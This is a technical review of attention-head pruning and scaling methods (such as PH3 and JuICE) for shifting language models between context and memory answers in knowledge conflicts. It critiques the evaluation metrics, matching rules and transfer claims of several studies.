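# Measuring the transfer and side effects of attention-head interventions for context faithfulness

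## How attention heads are pruned or scaled to favour the supplied text

A language model stores many facts from training in its parameters, and its user can supply more in the prompt, such as a search result, a contract or a corrected date. The two sources usually agree. A knowledge conflict is a prompt whose text supports one answer while the model's training supports another. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) introduced an example that several later papers reuse: "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" London is the context answer, which the supplied text supports, and Warsaw is the memory answer, which the model gives without that text. Models also give other answers, and a common one is the name of the country.

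The example of Poland's capital being London is artificial so that the two answers are easy to tell apart. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a more natural case. In training data from before the 2026 World Cup final, Argentina is the champion, but a sentence in the prompt reporting Spain's win should override that.

Context faithfulness is how far a model's output follows the supplied text. Some methods try to raise it by instructing the model to follow the text, training it further, or changing the rule that picks tokens from its predictions. Attention-head interventions instead switch off or rescale a few internal parts of the model while it runs, without changing its parameters. An operator can turn these interventions on or off for each request, but needs access to the model's internals, so the research uses openly released models. The same interventions can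 also favour the answer from the model's memory, which is useful when someone has planted false text in the prompt.

### What an attention head adds

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each token of the prompt, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write this step as a plain sum. For any one token,

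$$\text{state after the layer} = \text{state before it} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final token's state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the usual choice for the next token is the most probable one.

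An attention block consists of several heads working side by side. Pythia-1.4b, a small research model, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, 384 in all; GPT-2 XL has 1,200. For each token $i$, a head computes attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one over token $i$ and the tokens before it and set how much it draws on each. It also computes a value vector $v_j$ for each token. Its contribution to the hidden state is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by the head's own slice of the block's output matrix:

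$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O.$$

The contributions of all heads add up, so one can isolate what a single head adds, delete it, or multiply it by a number. In the Poland prompt, one head at the final position may draw on the token "London" and add a vector that raises London's logit, while another may draw on "Poland" and raise Warsaw's. A context head is one whose output raises the context answer's logit on the data used to select the head, and a memory head is one whose output raises the memory answer's logit on such data. The definitions specify the data because a head's output depends on the prompt.

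### Scaling one head

Yu and colleagues tested whether a single head could shift the model's answer between the city given in the prompt and the one it had memorised. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which produced 62,992 prompts like the Poland example. For each prompt, they let the model write a whole sentence and checked which of the two cities appeared in it.

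To score a head, they projected its output at the final position directly onto the vocabulary. With $u_{\text{London}}$ and $u_{\text{Warsaw}}$ standing for the columns of the unembedding matrix that produce the logits of the two cities, the score is the logit difference

$$d = o \cdot u_{\text{London}} - o \cdot u_{\text{Warsaw}}.$$

The head's own contribution favours the context answer when $d$ is positive and the memory answer when $d$ is negative. Computing $d$ takes one run of the model with no intervention.

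The selection set (the examples used to choose which heads to change) had 200 prompts. Yu and colleagues sorted their material into ten bins by how frequent the names are in the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models. They drew twenty prompts from each bin, ten on which the unmodified model gave the context answer and ten on which it gave the memory answer, and ran them in batches of five. The scores varied between batches, but some heads consistently had an effect in the same direction, and those became the candidates.

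The logit difference produced this shortlist. To choose one head from it, they multiplied each candidate's value vectors by a factor $\alpha$, tried a range of factors on the same 200 prompts, and kept the head whose best $\alpha$ had the strongest effect in the intended direction. Scaling the value vectors is equivalent to scaling the head's output, because replacing every $v_j$ with $\alpha v_j$ in the output formula turns $o_i$ into $\alpha o_i$.

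Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves the head unchanged, and $\alpha = 0$ prunes it by removing its contribution. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the contribution, so a head that raised Warsaw's logit now lowers it. Yu and colleagues' most successful setting used negative factors on the memory head, although they describe it as turning the head down. For the memory head they chose in Pythia-1.4b (head 7 of layer 15, or 15.7), the main text gives $\alpha = -0.7$, but an appendix plots the same head at $-1.5$. The corresponding factors were $-2.8$ in Pythia-2.8b and $-6.8$ in GPT-2 XL. They also tried amplifying a context head, with factors as high as 10.

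### Pruning several heads: PH3

Jin and colleagues took up the idea of opposing heads a year later and changed both steps of the procedure. Their method, PH3 (short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing"), scores a head by intervening on it rather than by projecting its output, then removes a group of heads.

They first kept only those questions that the model answers correctly with no supplied text, so that a memory answer exists for the false statement to contradict. To find the heads that matter for context answers, they used prompts on which the unmodified model gave the context answer, and put each prompt $x$ through three runs:

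1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder for an unknown word replaces the false capital, and record the output of every head again.
3. Run it on the original prompt once more with all heads frozen at their outputs from the first run, except for the one head under test, which receives its output from the corrupted run.

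The freezing keeps the outputs of later heads from changing in response to the swap, so those changes do not affect the score. Jin and colleagues had tried a gradient-based score that took less compute and measured how sensitive the model's loss is to each head's output. They moved away from it because it mixes the target head's influence with that of other heads.

The importance of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is the average change in the gap between the probabilities of the two answers:

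$$S_c^{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(P_x(a_c) - P_x(a_m)\big) - \big(P_{\tilde{x}}(a_c) - P_{\tilde{x}}(a_m)\big)\Big].$$

Here $a_c$ is the context answer and $a_m$ is the memory answer. The term with $\tilde{x}$ must mean the third run, with the swapped head. If it meant the probabilities on the corrupted prompt, as the notation literally says, it would be the same for every head and could not be used to rank them. The paper also has a small inconsistency in the third step, which it describes as measuring a change in logits, while the formula uses probabilities.

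In an invented example, the unmodified model gives London, the context answer, a probability of 0.6 and Warsaw 0.3, a gap of 0.3. With one head's output swapped, London rises to 0.7 and Warsaw falls to 0.2, a gap of 0.5. The head's score is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$. The negative score means that the head's normal output reduced London's lead over Warsaw, which makes the head a candidate for pruning. A head that copies "London" from the text would get a positive score, because swapping in its output from a prompt without London shrinks the gap.

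To favour the supplied text, PH3 sorts all heads by $S_c$ from the most negative upwards and sets the output of the first $k$ per cent to zero, so there is no $\alpha$ to tune. Jin and colleagues tried $k$ = 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15 and chose among these on a development set of 200 examples. For knowledge conflicts, $k$ = 5 usually worked best, and they usually used $k$ = 3 for answering general questions from retrieved passages. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, five per cent is 60 heads and fifteen per cent is 180, so PH3 is a much larger intervention than rescaling one head.

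A separate score, $S_m$, is used for the opposite goal of favouring memory. To compute it, Jin and colleagues blanked out the country's name in both the statement and the question, left the false capital in place, and reversed the two answers in the formula. The heads that PH3 prunes to favour context are not necessarily the strongest memory heads. The two scores come from different corrupted prompts and different sets of original prompts, so a head can rank low on $S_c$ without ranking high on $S_m$. The choice of prompts for $S_c$ is also slightly odd, because PH3 picks the heads to prune using cases in which the model already followed the supplied text, while the pruning is meant to help in cases where it did not. Yu and colleagues used both kinds of case.

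*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) introduces JuICE, which runs the model twice and adds scaled attention-head outputs from the first run during the second.

### Changing the output or changing where a head attends

Scaling and pruning act on everything a head adds to the hidden state. They don't change its attention weights, so the head still draws on the same tokens in the same proportions. Other interventions edit those weights directly.

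In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted the model to redefine a fact ("iPhone was developed by Google") and then complete the same sentence. They picked single entries of a head's attention matrix, such as the weight with which the final token attends to "Google", and multiplied each by $\alpha$. They did this after the softmax that makes the weights sum to one, so the head's other weights did not change.

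The difference is easy to see when the two edits stand side by side. Leaving out the output matrix, which is the same in both, and writing $p$ for the position whose weight changes:

$$\text{output scaling: } \alpha \sum_j A_{ij} v_j \qquad\qquad \text{attention reweighting: } \sum_j A_{ij} v_j + (\alpha - 1) A_{ip} v_p.$$

Output scaling multiplies every token's contribution to the head's output, while reweighting multiplies only the contribution from position $p$. The two have nearly the same effect if the head attends almost entirely to the token at $p$, which may well happen in a two-sentence prompt about capitals. Their effects differ in a prompt of several pages, where the head spreads its attention over many tokens.

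Reweighting after the softmax also usually increases the size of the head's output. If the weight on "Google" was 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 5, the new weight is 1.5 and the weights sum to 2.2 instead of 1. An edit made before the softmax would keep the sum at 1 by shrinking the other weights, which is closer to the usual idea of redirecting attention.

Increasing attention to the supplied text does not necessarily make a model more faithful to it. Ortu and colleagues found that the most active heads in GPT-2 attend to the position of the false answer in the prompt, whichever answer they promote. Some of these heads lower the logit of the token they attend to. Scaling up their attention to the false answer, "Google", therefore strengthened the true one, "Apple", as the experiment intended. An intervention that changes where a head attends should also be checked for its effect on what the head writes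 into the hidden state.

In practice, reweighting a single attention entry requires knowing which position holds the answer, while output scaling needs only the list of heads. The position is known in advance in a fixed template, but in a retrieved document someone would first have to find the answer, which is the task the model is meant to perform. Jin and colleagues used both kinds of edit, setting attention weights to zero to trace how information reaches the final token and setting head outputs to zero to control the answer.

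### Choices that can inflate a result

To prune or scale heads, researchers search over many heads and settings, keep the combination that worked best, and report how well it works. Four choices determine how much of the reported gain would hold on new data.

The selection set is the least visible of these choices, but it can change which heads are found. With another sample, Yu and colleagues found a different memory head in Pythia-1.4b, head 11.11, with a similar effect. They left it out of the main text because its weights were harder to interpret. A selection procedure can therefore return a head that works on the sample even if it isn't the only head with that function. The subject of the examples matters too. According to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), some heads, most often ones that promote the true answer, encode information about the domain of the two answers. Selecting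 heads using only examples about capitals may therefore find heads that specialise in place names.

The number of examples used to select heads also affects accuracy, more for LLaMA2-7B than for Gemma-2b. Li and colleagues ran PH3 with 200 selection examples and with four, and averaged accuracy over five datasets on which the context answer counts as correct. LLaMA2-7B scored 34.9 per cent unmodified, 37.1 per cent with four examples and 51.9 per cent with 200, so most of the gain depended on the larger set. Gemma-2b scored 45.0 per cent unmodified, 55.8 per cent with four examples and 60.0 per cent with 200.

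The wording of the prompts is part of the selection set, and it strongly affects how unmodified models answer. Fouilhé and colleagues held the false statement fixed and changed only the form of the question. Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer in 0.0 per cent of cases with the question format of Yu and colleagues, and in 95.0 per cent when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. A head intervention can gain almost nothing with the first wording, because there are no memory answers to correct, while almost every example is available for conversion with the second. A gain in percentage points therefore depends on the template as well as the heads. The wording also determines which examples enter the selection set as "memory" cases.

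The number of heads needs tuning, because the effects of individually helpful heads do not add up. Li and colleagues tried to restore Gemma-2b's memory answer on coherent conflicts, in which a whole paragraph supports the false answer. The memory answer had a probability of 0.03 in the unmodified model. Zeroing the single best head raised it to 0.12 and zeroing the top three raised it to 0.24, but zeroing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. PH3's results also rise and then fall as $k$ grows when it favours the text. On questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-2 XL's recall (whether its output contains the correct answer) rose from 45.6 per cent without the intervention to 47.1 at $k = 1$ and 52.2 at $k = 3$, then fell to 49.4 at $k = 5$. Part of the peak at $k = 3$ is luck if that value was chosen using the test questions rather than separate data.

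The scaling factor $\alpha$ widens the search further because it can take any size and either sign. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a reproduction of the work by Ortu and colleagues, describes the original choice of heads, number of heads and scaling factor as "somewhat arbitrarily decided". The reproduction applied a factor of 5 to two heads in Llama 3.1 8B and then tried a factor of 50. A factor of 50 probably pushes the hidden state far outside anything that training produced, and such a setting can score well on the one quantity under test and badly on everything else. In JuICE, Li and colleagues narrow the search somewhat by fixing the number of heads (at five, for example) and setting the scaling factors on validation data.

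Results also depend on the data used for tuning and how far it differs from the test data. Yu and colleagues used the same 200 prompts to shortlist heads, choose one and set its $\alpha$. On 100 examples of one kind, a success rate around 80 per cent has a standard error of about four points, and the best of many noisy settings will look better than it is. This bias hardly matters for an effect as large as theirs (context answers rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent on the full set of prompts), but it could account for much of a gain of three or four points. The more serious limitation is that the full set uses the same sentence about the same countries, so it tests new combinations of country and false capital but no new kind of fact.

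Jin and colleagues scored heads only on facts about capitals and used the same ranking for other relations. However, they still changed the number of heads, $k$, with the task, using five for conflicts and three for retrieved passages. A strict test of transfer would choose the heads, their number and any scaling factor on one kind of fact, then keep them all unchanged for another.

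## What the scores count and what they leave out

Some obvious scores for a strict transfer test can improve while the model gets worse at reading the text. This can happen because some outputs give neither the context answer nor the memory answer. If pruning replaces a memory answer with one of these outputs, a score that tracks only memory answers improves.

### Memory, context and other answers

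Jin and colleagues sort each output into one of three classes. If $f_m$ outputs give the memory answer, $f_c$ give the context answer and $f_o$ give something else, the memory usage rate RM and the context usage rate RC are

$$RM = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c + f_o}, \qquad RC = \frac{f_c}{f_m + f_c + f_o}.$$

Their main result is an average rise of 38.5 points in RC across eight models, and RC is the right measure of faithfulness. They don't report the share of other answers, but it can be calculated as $RO = 1 - RM - RC$.

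The subtraction matters most for OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. Jin and colleagues pruned heads to favour the text, then gave the model a false statement of the form "Poland is in the continent of Asia" and asked for the continent. Before pruning, RM was 19.2 per cent and RC was 80.8, which leaves no other answers. After pruning, RM was 1.6 and RC was 44.1, so

$$RO = 100 - 1.6 - 44.1 = 54.3 \text{ per cent.}$$

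More than half of the outputs now gave neither continent. Memory answers fell by 17.6 points to 1.6 per cent, as intended, but context answers fell by 36.7 points. The 1.6 is in bold in the results table as the lowest memory rate of any method on that dataset. A score that ignored other answers, $RC/(RM+RC)$, would have risen from 80.8 to 96.5 per cent on the same outputs.

Pythia-6.9B failed less severely on World Capital D, a version of the capitals data in which GPT-3.5 rewrote the one-line false statement as a document. Memory answers fell by 40.4 points, while context answers rose by only 4.8 points and other answers rose by 35.6.

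| Model and dataset | Memory, before and after | Context, before and after | Other, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, Continent | 19.2 → 1.6 | 80.8 → 44.1 | 0.0 → 54.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B, World Capital D | 74.8 → 34.4 | 25.2 → 30.0 | 0.0 → 35.6 |
| GPT-J, Continent | 43.2 → 8.0 | 56.8 → 64.9 | 0.0 → 27.1 |
| Pythia-12B, World Capital D | 64.6 → 56.9 | 35.4 → 33.3 | 0.0 → 9.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B, World Capital | 60.6 → 6.2 | 39.4 → 92.1 | 0.0 → 1.7 |

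The last row of the table is closer to the typical case. Across the forty combinations of eight models and five datasets, the share of other answers exceeds 10 per cent after pruning in eight. Context use falls in two, both of which are in the table.

The zeros in the "before" column are odd, because small models writing free text usually produce some stray answers. RM and RC add up to 100 per cent, or very nearly, for every unmodified model, and Jin and colleagues don't explain why. They may have dropped the examples on which the unmodified model gave some other answer, in which case any change to the model could only raise the share of other answers. Just instructing GPT-2 XL to rely on its memory, without modifying any attention heads, produced 40.4 per cent other answers on the Continent questions.

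This selection effect probably doesn't account for much of OPT-1.3B's 54.3 per cent, because the model gave other answers to only 0.4 per cent of the same questions when instructed to follow the text. When Jin and colleagues combined the instruction with pruning, context answers rose back to 92.1 per cent. So the pruned model could still copy a continent from the text, but the question alone no longer prompted it to.

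### What the other answers contain

Jin and colleagues only count other answers, while Yu and colleagues describe some in an appendix on Pythia-1.4b. About 31 per cent of that model's outputs named neither city before any intervention, and 77 per cent of those repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

Here the intervention reduced other answers to about 10 per cent. Context answers rose by 60 points and memory answers fell by 39, so on balance about a third of the gain came from other answers. The number of outputs that open with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" also rose, from 7,961 to 57,440 out of 62,992, and 92 per cent of the 57,440 gave the context answer. Yu and colleagues suspect that the edit made the model copy more from the prompt. If so, some of the gain depends on the prompt containing a sentence that the model can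 repeat word for word.

The appendix also reports that 83 per cent of the outputs that repeated the country became memory answers after the edit. That can't be right, since those alone would make up about 20 per cent of all outputs, and the memory share had dropped to 4 per cent. Presumably they became context answers.

### Scores with one accepted answer

Many question-answering papers score each output against a single reference. Exact match gives 1 if the output equals an accepted answer after minor clean-up (usually of capitals, punctuation and articles), and 0 otherwise. Recall measures how much of the reference appears anywhere in the output. In its token form, for reference $a$ and output $y$,

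$$\text{recall}(y, a) = \frac{\text{number of tokens of } a \text{ that occur in } y}{\text{number of tokens of } a}.$$

A stricter version gives credit only when the whole reference appears. Jin and colleagues use recall for their Natural Questions test, citing earlier work for it without printing a formula. They gave the model five retrieved passages per question, at least one of them relevant. The reference is the true answer, which the model may also remember from training, so higher recall means more correct answers but is little evidence of where the model got them. Recall also doesn't penalize extra text, so an output that lists five candidate cities gets full marks if one of them is correct.

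Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, a benchmark of methods that change how much a model uses its context, score relevant and irrelevant text differently. Their binary context utilisation score (BCU) is

$$\text{BCU} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the text is relevant and the prediction is } t_C,\\ 1 & \text{if the text is irrelevant and the prediction is } t_M,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

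Here $t_C$ is the token the text supports and $t_M$ is the token the model predicts with no text. On conflicting text, average BCU equals RC. The second line is the useful addition because it penalises a model that copies a name from a sentence unrelated to the question.

The average score across kinds of text is much less informative than the separate scores. On the benchmark's version of CounterFact, a set of one-sentence facts, GPT-4.1 mini scored 99.4 with true text, 2.6 with conflicting text and 92.4 with irrelevant text. Cohere's Command A scored 100.0, 100.0 and 4.1. GPT-4.1 mini almost always answered from memory and Command A almost always copied from the text, but their averages are close, at 64.8 and 68.0. Hagström and colleagues also had to abandon average BCU when tuning the parameters of one decoding method, because the search led to settings that ignored the text altogether,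 which earns a perfect score on irrelevant text.

The memory answer $t_M$ doesn't have to be true, so a model can lose a point for replacing a wrong memory answer with the correct one. In 244 (14 per cent) of the Natural Questions examples labelled irrelevant, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after seeing the text. Some of those passages were probably relevant after all. Others were just a page heading, such as "Scythe" for a question about the grim reaper's weapon.

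A zero on conflicting text can also mean either a memory answer or some other answer. The benchmark also reports accuracy against the true answer, which roughly separates the two when a model knows almost every fact in the set. For Pythia-6.9B on conflicting CounterFact text, the share of answers matching neither the text nor the true answer is 6.3 per cent before PH3 and 7.8 per cent after, so nearly all the lost memory answers became context answers. The same model produced far more other answers on the World Capital D documents.

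A second score, continuous context utilisation (CCU), uses probabilities. If the probability of the relevant token is $p_0$ without the text and $p_1$ with it,

$$\text{CCU} = \begin{cases} (p_1 - p_0)/(1 - p_0) & \text{if } p_1 \ge p_0,\\ (p_1 - p_0)/p_0 & \text{if } p_1 < p_0.\end{cases}$$

CCU scores the change in a token's probability when text is added to the prompt, using $t_C$ for relevant text and $t_M$ for irrelevant text. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 is half of the possible increase and scores 0.5, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is 80% of the possible decrease and scores −0.8. CCU can detect shifts too small to change the top prediction, but it requires the model's probabilities, so Hagström and colleagues could not compute it for the models they reached through an API.

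### Where matching rules go wrong

All of these scores need a rule for deciding which answer an output gives. The invented outputs below respond to the Poland prompt, where London is the context answer, and the table assumes that "London" is one token.

| Output | Exact match | First token | Contains "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of Poland is London. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
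| London, according to the text, but really Warsaw. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not London. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| London London London London | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Britain's capital | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues apply the rule in the last column to both cities, but don't explain how they count a sentence that names both. In the results of Jin and colleagues, prompted Pythia-6.9B gives 31.7 per cent memory answers and 75.6 per cent context answers, which add up to 107.3 per cent. Double counting might explain this total, but a typing error would explain it just as well.

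The benchmark scores only the first token. Given a false statement that the White Stripes came from Bristol, Qwen2.5-7B produced "B" as its first token, which counts as the context answer even though other names also start with B. Similarly, "New" counts as New York City. For Natural Questions, the accuracy score accepts any token of the reference, so "July" is enough for "15 July". First-token scoring can't detect a hedge, a loop or a retraction, because these come later in the output. None of the three groups reports how often its models hedged or retracted an answer. Head interventions could plausibly make both more common by leaving some of the memory signal in place.

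Aliases cause the opposite error, since a correct answer under another name counts as "other". Yu and colleagues accepted six extra names across 248 capitals. When they applied the same heads to CounterFact, the shares of memory answers and context answers both fell, and they suggested that a wider list of accepted answers might be needed. A less specific answer can also count as wrong. With an irrelevant sentence about Denmark in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer for the White Stripes' origin from Detroit to Michigan and scored zero. Under PH3 its first token was "C", with a probability of 0.94, and the score doesn't show which word the model was starting.

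### Keeping only the facts a model knows

Researchers usually discard questions that the model can't answer on its own, and Jin and colleagues do this separately for each model. The filter makes the classes clean, but the result then describes only questions that the model can answer on its own.

The filter removes unfamiliar facts, which are the ones people most need to supply a document for. Suppose a model knows 60 per cent of the facts in a collection, and an intervention raises context use by 40 points on those facts but has no effect on the rest. The filtered test would show a gain of 40 points, while the gain over the whole collection would be 24 points. The intervention might also make the model worse at reading about unfamiliar subjects, and the filtered test would not detect this.

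The model probably gives the memory answer more often on the facts that remain, which leaves more room for a gain. Yu and colleagues found that Pythia-1.4b gave the memory answer more often for countries that appear more often in its training data, and it is most likely to recall those countries' capitals correctly.

The filter also requires the memory answer to be true, which excludes outdated facts such as the previous World Cup winner. The supplied text in the filtered data is always false, so every successful conversion changes a correct answer into an incorrect one.

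Separate filtering gives each model its own test set, and a larger model's set will usually contain more obscure facts. Hagström and colleagues avoid this by building one CounterFact set from facts that Pythia-6.9B recalls correctly and using it for eleven models. The other models don't always recall these facts. Without any context, GPT-2 XL answers 71.8 per cent correctly and GPT-4.1 answers 97.7 per cent. The set is also narrow, since about 80 per cent of the facts concern capitals.

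### The least a report should contain

A short report can expose damage if it gives the shares of answers classed as "memory", "context" and "other" before and after the intervention, on the same examples. These shares show only net changes, so a three-by-three table of how answers moved between categories would be better, along with some of the "other" answers printed in full.

The evaluation also needs to test the model with the same heads pruned but no conflict, using both text that agrees with its memory and text that is irrelevant. With PH3, Qwen2.5-7B gave the context answer for 96.3 per cent of conflicting CounterFact examples, but with irrelevant text it kept its memory answer in only 16.7 per cent of cases, down from 79.0, a drop the conflict score doesn't measure.

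The no-conflict condition needs enough examples to give a useful score. In DRUID, the benchmark's fact-checking dataset, 66 of the 83 irrelevant examples went into the development set, leaving 17 for the test set. Each test example changes the score by 5.9 percentage points, and a score of 70.6 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points.

Error bars should show the uncertainty that comes from the choice of examples, which for templated data means resampling facts rather than individual prompts. The 62,992 capital prompts reuse 248 countries, so treating the prompts as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is. The error bars in the benchmark's summary plot instead show the spread between models.

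The choice of heads also adds uncertainty, since Yu and colleagues selected head 11.11 when they used another sample. An interval computed for head 15.7 alone leaves this uncertainty out. Researchers could repeat the whole selection on about ten samples and report the range of all three shares, to show how much of a gain depends on the examples drawn.

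## Transfer to other facts, text formats and datasets

Papers on head interventions use "generalisation" for three different results. Researchers may choose heads on one kind of fact and change the same heads for another kind. They may keep the facts and the heads but change the form of the text, for instance from one sentence to a paragraph. Or they may repeat the whole search on a new model and find that it works there too. This third result shows that the search method is useful, but not that a chosen head transfers, since head 15.7 of one model has no counterpart in another. Jin and colleagues claim cross-relation, cross-format and cross-model generalisation for PH3, but their cross-model result is a repeated search, because they scored the heads of each of their eight models separately.

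These methods are much more useful to an operator who can build one selection set and reuse the resulting list of heads than to one who has to build a new set for every kind of document.

### One head, from capitals to CounterFact

Yu and colleagues scaled head 15.7 of Pythia-1.4b by −0.7, which raised context answers on the full set of capital-city prompts from 26 to 86.2 per cent and cut memory answers from 43 to 4 per cent. The edit also removed the effect of a country's frequency in the training data, leaving the rates nearly the same across all ten frequency bins. Amplifying a context head did much less: it raised context answers by 12 percentage points and cut memory answers by about 20, and the effect of frequency remained.

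Yu and colleagues then applied both head interventions, with the same factors, to CounterFact, whose one-sentence facts cover companies, people and dates as well as places. A prompt states something false and then begins a paraphrase of the same sentence: "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". They kept only the facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. Either intervention made context answers and memory answers less frequent and invalid answers more frequent. They report only the direction of these changes in the text, without percentages.

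Their explanation comes from the weights of head 15.7. When the head attends to a token with hidden state $x$, it writes $x W_V W_O$ into the current position, where $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the value vector. A singular value decomposition splits this product into separate directions:

$$x W_V W_O = \sum_k s_k\,(x \cdot u_k)\, v_k.$$

Each $v_k$ is a direction in which the head can write, $u_k$ is the input that triggers it, and $s_k$ is its strength. Yu and colleagues projected each direction onto the vocabulary and listed the ten tokens it promotes most. One list for head 15.7 includes "Italy", "Giovanni" and "Naples", and another includes "Greece" and "Athens". They conclude that the head promotes geographical terms and doesn't represent truth in general. Reversing its output would then make the name of the right city less likely, but have no useful effect on the name of a computer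 chip's maker.

This is plausible, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Many of the lists for head 15.7 contain mostly fragments such as "KM" and "BN", so calling them geographical is a matter of judgement. A bigger problem is that amplifying a context head also failed on CounterFact, though that head's lists show no geographical pattern. (The paper numbers this head 19.4 in the analysis of the weights and 19.14 in the charts of the intervention, so the head that was analysed may not be the one that was scaled.) The test also changed the text format along with the facts, because the capital prompts end in a question and the CounterFact prompts end in an unfinished sentence. Splitting the results by relation would help, because if geography is the reason, the edit should still work on CounterFact prompts about places.

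### PH3, relation by relation

Jin and colleagues changed fewer things at once, applying their World Capital ranking of heads to four other datasets. These were World Capital D (the document version of the capitals data), Official Language (questions about the official language of a city or country), Country (questions about which country a city is in) and Continent.

The headline gain of 38.5 points in context use comes from the World Capital dataset, so it measures success on the kind of fact used to choose the heads. Jin and colleagues don't describe setting aside any countries for testing. They also don't give averages for the other datasets, so the averages below are calculated from their results for the eight models. The "share of possible gain" is the average gain divided by the difference between the average starting rate and 100 per cent.

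| Dataset | Context answers before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain (%) | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 50.3 | 88.8 | 38.5 | 77 | 28.1 to 52.7 |
| World Capital D | 39.6 | 69.2 | 29.6 | 49 | −2.1 to 69.4 |
| Country | 62.5 | 87.6 | 25.1 | 67 | 11.7 to 47.9 |
| Official Language | 72.7 | 86.7 | 13.9 | 51 | 0.3 to 32.1 |
| Continent | 71.5 | 79.5 | 8.0 | 28 | −36.7 to 33.6 |

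The ranking depends on whether one measures gain in points or as a share of the possible gain. Country gains 13 points less than World Capital, but it starts higher and finishes at almost the same level, so the heads seem to transfer to it well. World Capital D gains more points than Country, but only because it starts so low. It finishes almost 20 points below World Capital, although it tests the same kind of fact. In these results, rewriting the false sentence as a document lowered the final score more than switching from capitals to the location of cities.

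When a model already gives the context answer to nearly all questions, a small gain is very little evidence about whether an intervention transfers. LLaMA2-13B already gave the context answer to 98.4 per cent of the Official Language questions, which left 1.6 points to gain, and PH3 gained 0.3. OPT-2.7B started at 95.7 per cent on Continent and gained 2.9. Such cases also lower the average gain.

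Context use fell in two cases, OPT-1.3B on Continent and Pythia-12B on World Capital D. Without OPT-1.3B, the average gain on Continent would be 14.3 points instead of 8.0. Pythia-12B is less of an outlier, because Pythia-6.9B and OPT-1.3B gained only 4.8 and 5.9 points on the same documents. LLaMA2-7B rose from 4.0 to 73.4 per cent, which accounts for much of the average gain. Jin and colleagues write that PH3 transfers well to documents, which fairly describes the results for five of the eight models.

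PH3's results in the opposite direction help to separate the effect of the starting rate from a failure to transfer. To favour memory, Jin and colleagues pruned heads from a different ranking, also computed on World Capital. Memory answers were fairly rare on the other relations before pruning, so they had plenty of room to increase. The average gain, calculated the same way, was 44.1 points on Official Language, almost the same as the 44.0 on World Capital, but 26.6 on Continent and only 17.2 on Country. The small gain on Country can't be a ceiling effect, since memory answers rose from 37.5 per cent to only 54.7. Pruning may therefore transfer well to a relation in one direction but badly in the other.

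Starting rates of memory answers also vary too much between studies to be treated as a property of the relation. Before pruning, Jin and colleagues' eight models gave memory answers to about 27 per cent of the language questions and 50 per cent of the capital questions. Fouilhé and colleagues found the reverse order in their 31 models, with 58 per cent for languages and 30 per cent for capitals. They also found that stating the false capital twice instead of once raised every Pythia model's rate of context answers to between 85 and 97 per cent, so an intervention tested on that prompt could add at most 15 percentage points.

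A low rate of memory answers can also mean that the model never learned the facts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8B recalled none of the book authors that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, even when the prompt contained no false statement. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering for facts the model knows.

They also write that PH3 generalises better than their gradient-based method for choosing heads. But pruning the gradient-selected heads raised context use by only 5.2 points on World Capital, the selection set, averaged over the eight models, so there was little improvement that could transfer. On Country, pruning them raised context use by 11.5 points, more than on the selection set. The comparison is good evidence that path patching finds more useful heads, but weak evidence that they transfer better.

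### Whether the number of heads stayed fixed

Jin and colleagues ranked the heads using World Capital, but they may have used other data to choose the number to prune, $k$. They don't state whether each relation had its own development set of 200 examples for this choice. Pruning five per cent of heads was their usual setting, so they presumably used a different percentage in some cases. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, they tried pruning between about 10 and about 154.

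If the development examples came from the target relation, then the heads were ranked on World Capital, but the number of heads to use was chosen on the target relation. That would still be a kind of transfer, but it would save the operator little work, because 200 labelled examples of the target relation are as many as Li and colleagues used to run PH3's head search from scratch.

### Facts that aren't about places

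Every relation in PH3's transfer test concerns a city or a country. Jin and colleagues conclude from it that they have found "universal" memory and context heads, a much broader claim than four geography datasets can support. Li and colleagues ran a harder test, choosing heads on World Capital and applying them to questions about which sport an athlete plays, who wrote a book, who founded a company and where a company has its headquarters. They tested steering towards memory, so the prompt contains a false sentence and accuracy is the share of true answers.

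| Relation | Gemma-2b unmodified | With PH3 | With JuICE | LLaMA2-7B unmodified | With PH3 | With JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 15.1 | 64.3 | 95.1 | 22.3 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| Official Language | 23.5 | 72.8 | 86.4 | 46.9 | 90.7 | 93.8 |
| Athlete Sport | 18.1 | 71.6 | 95.4 | 9.0 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
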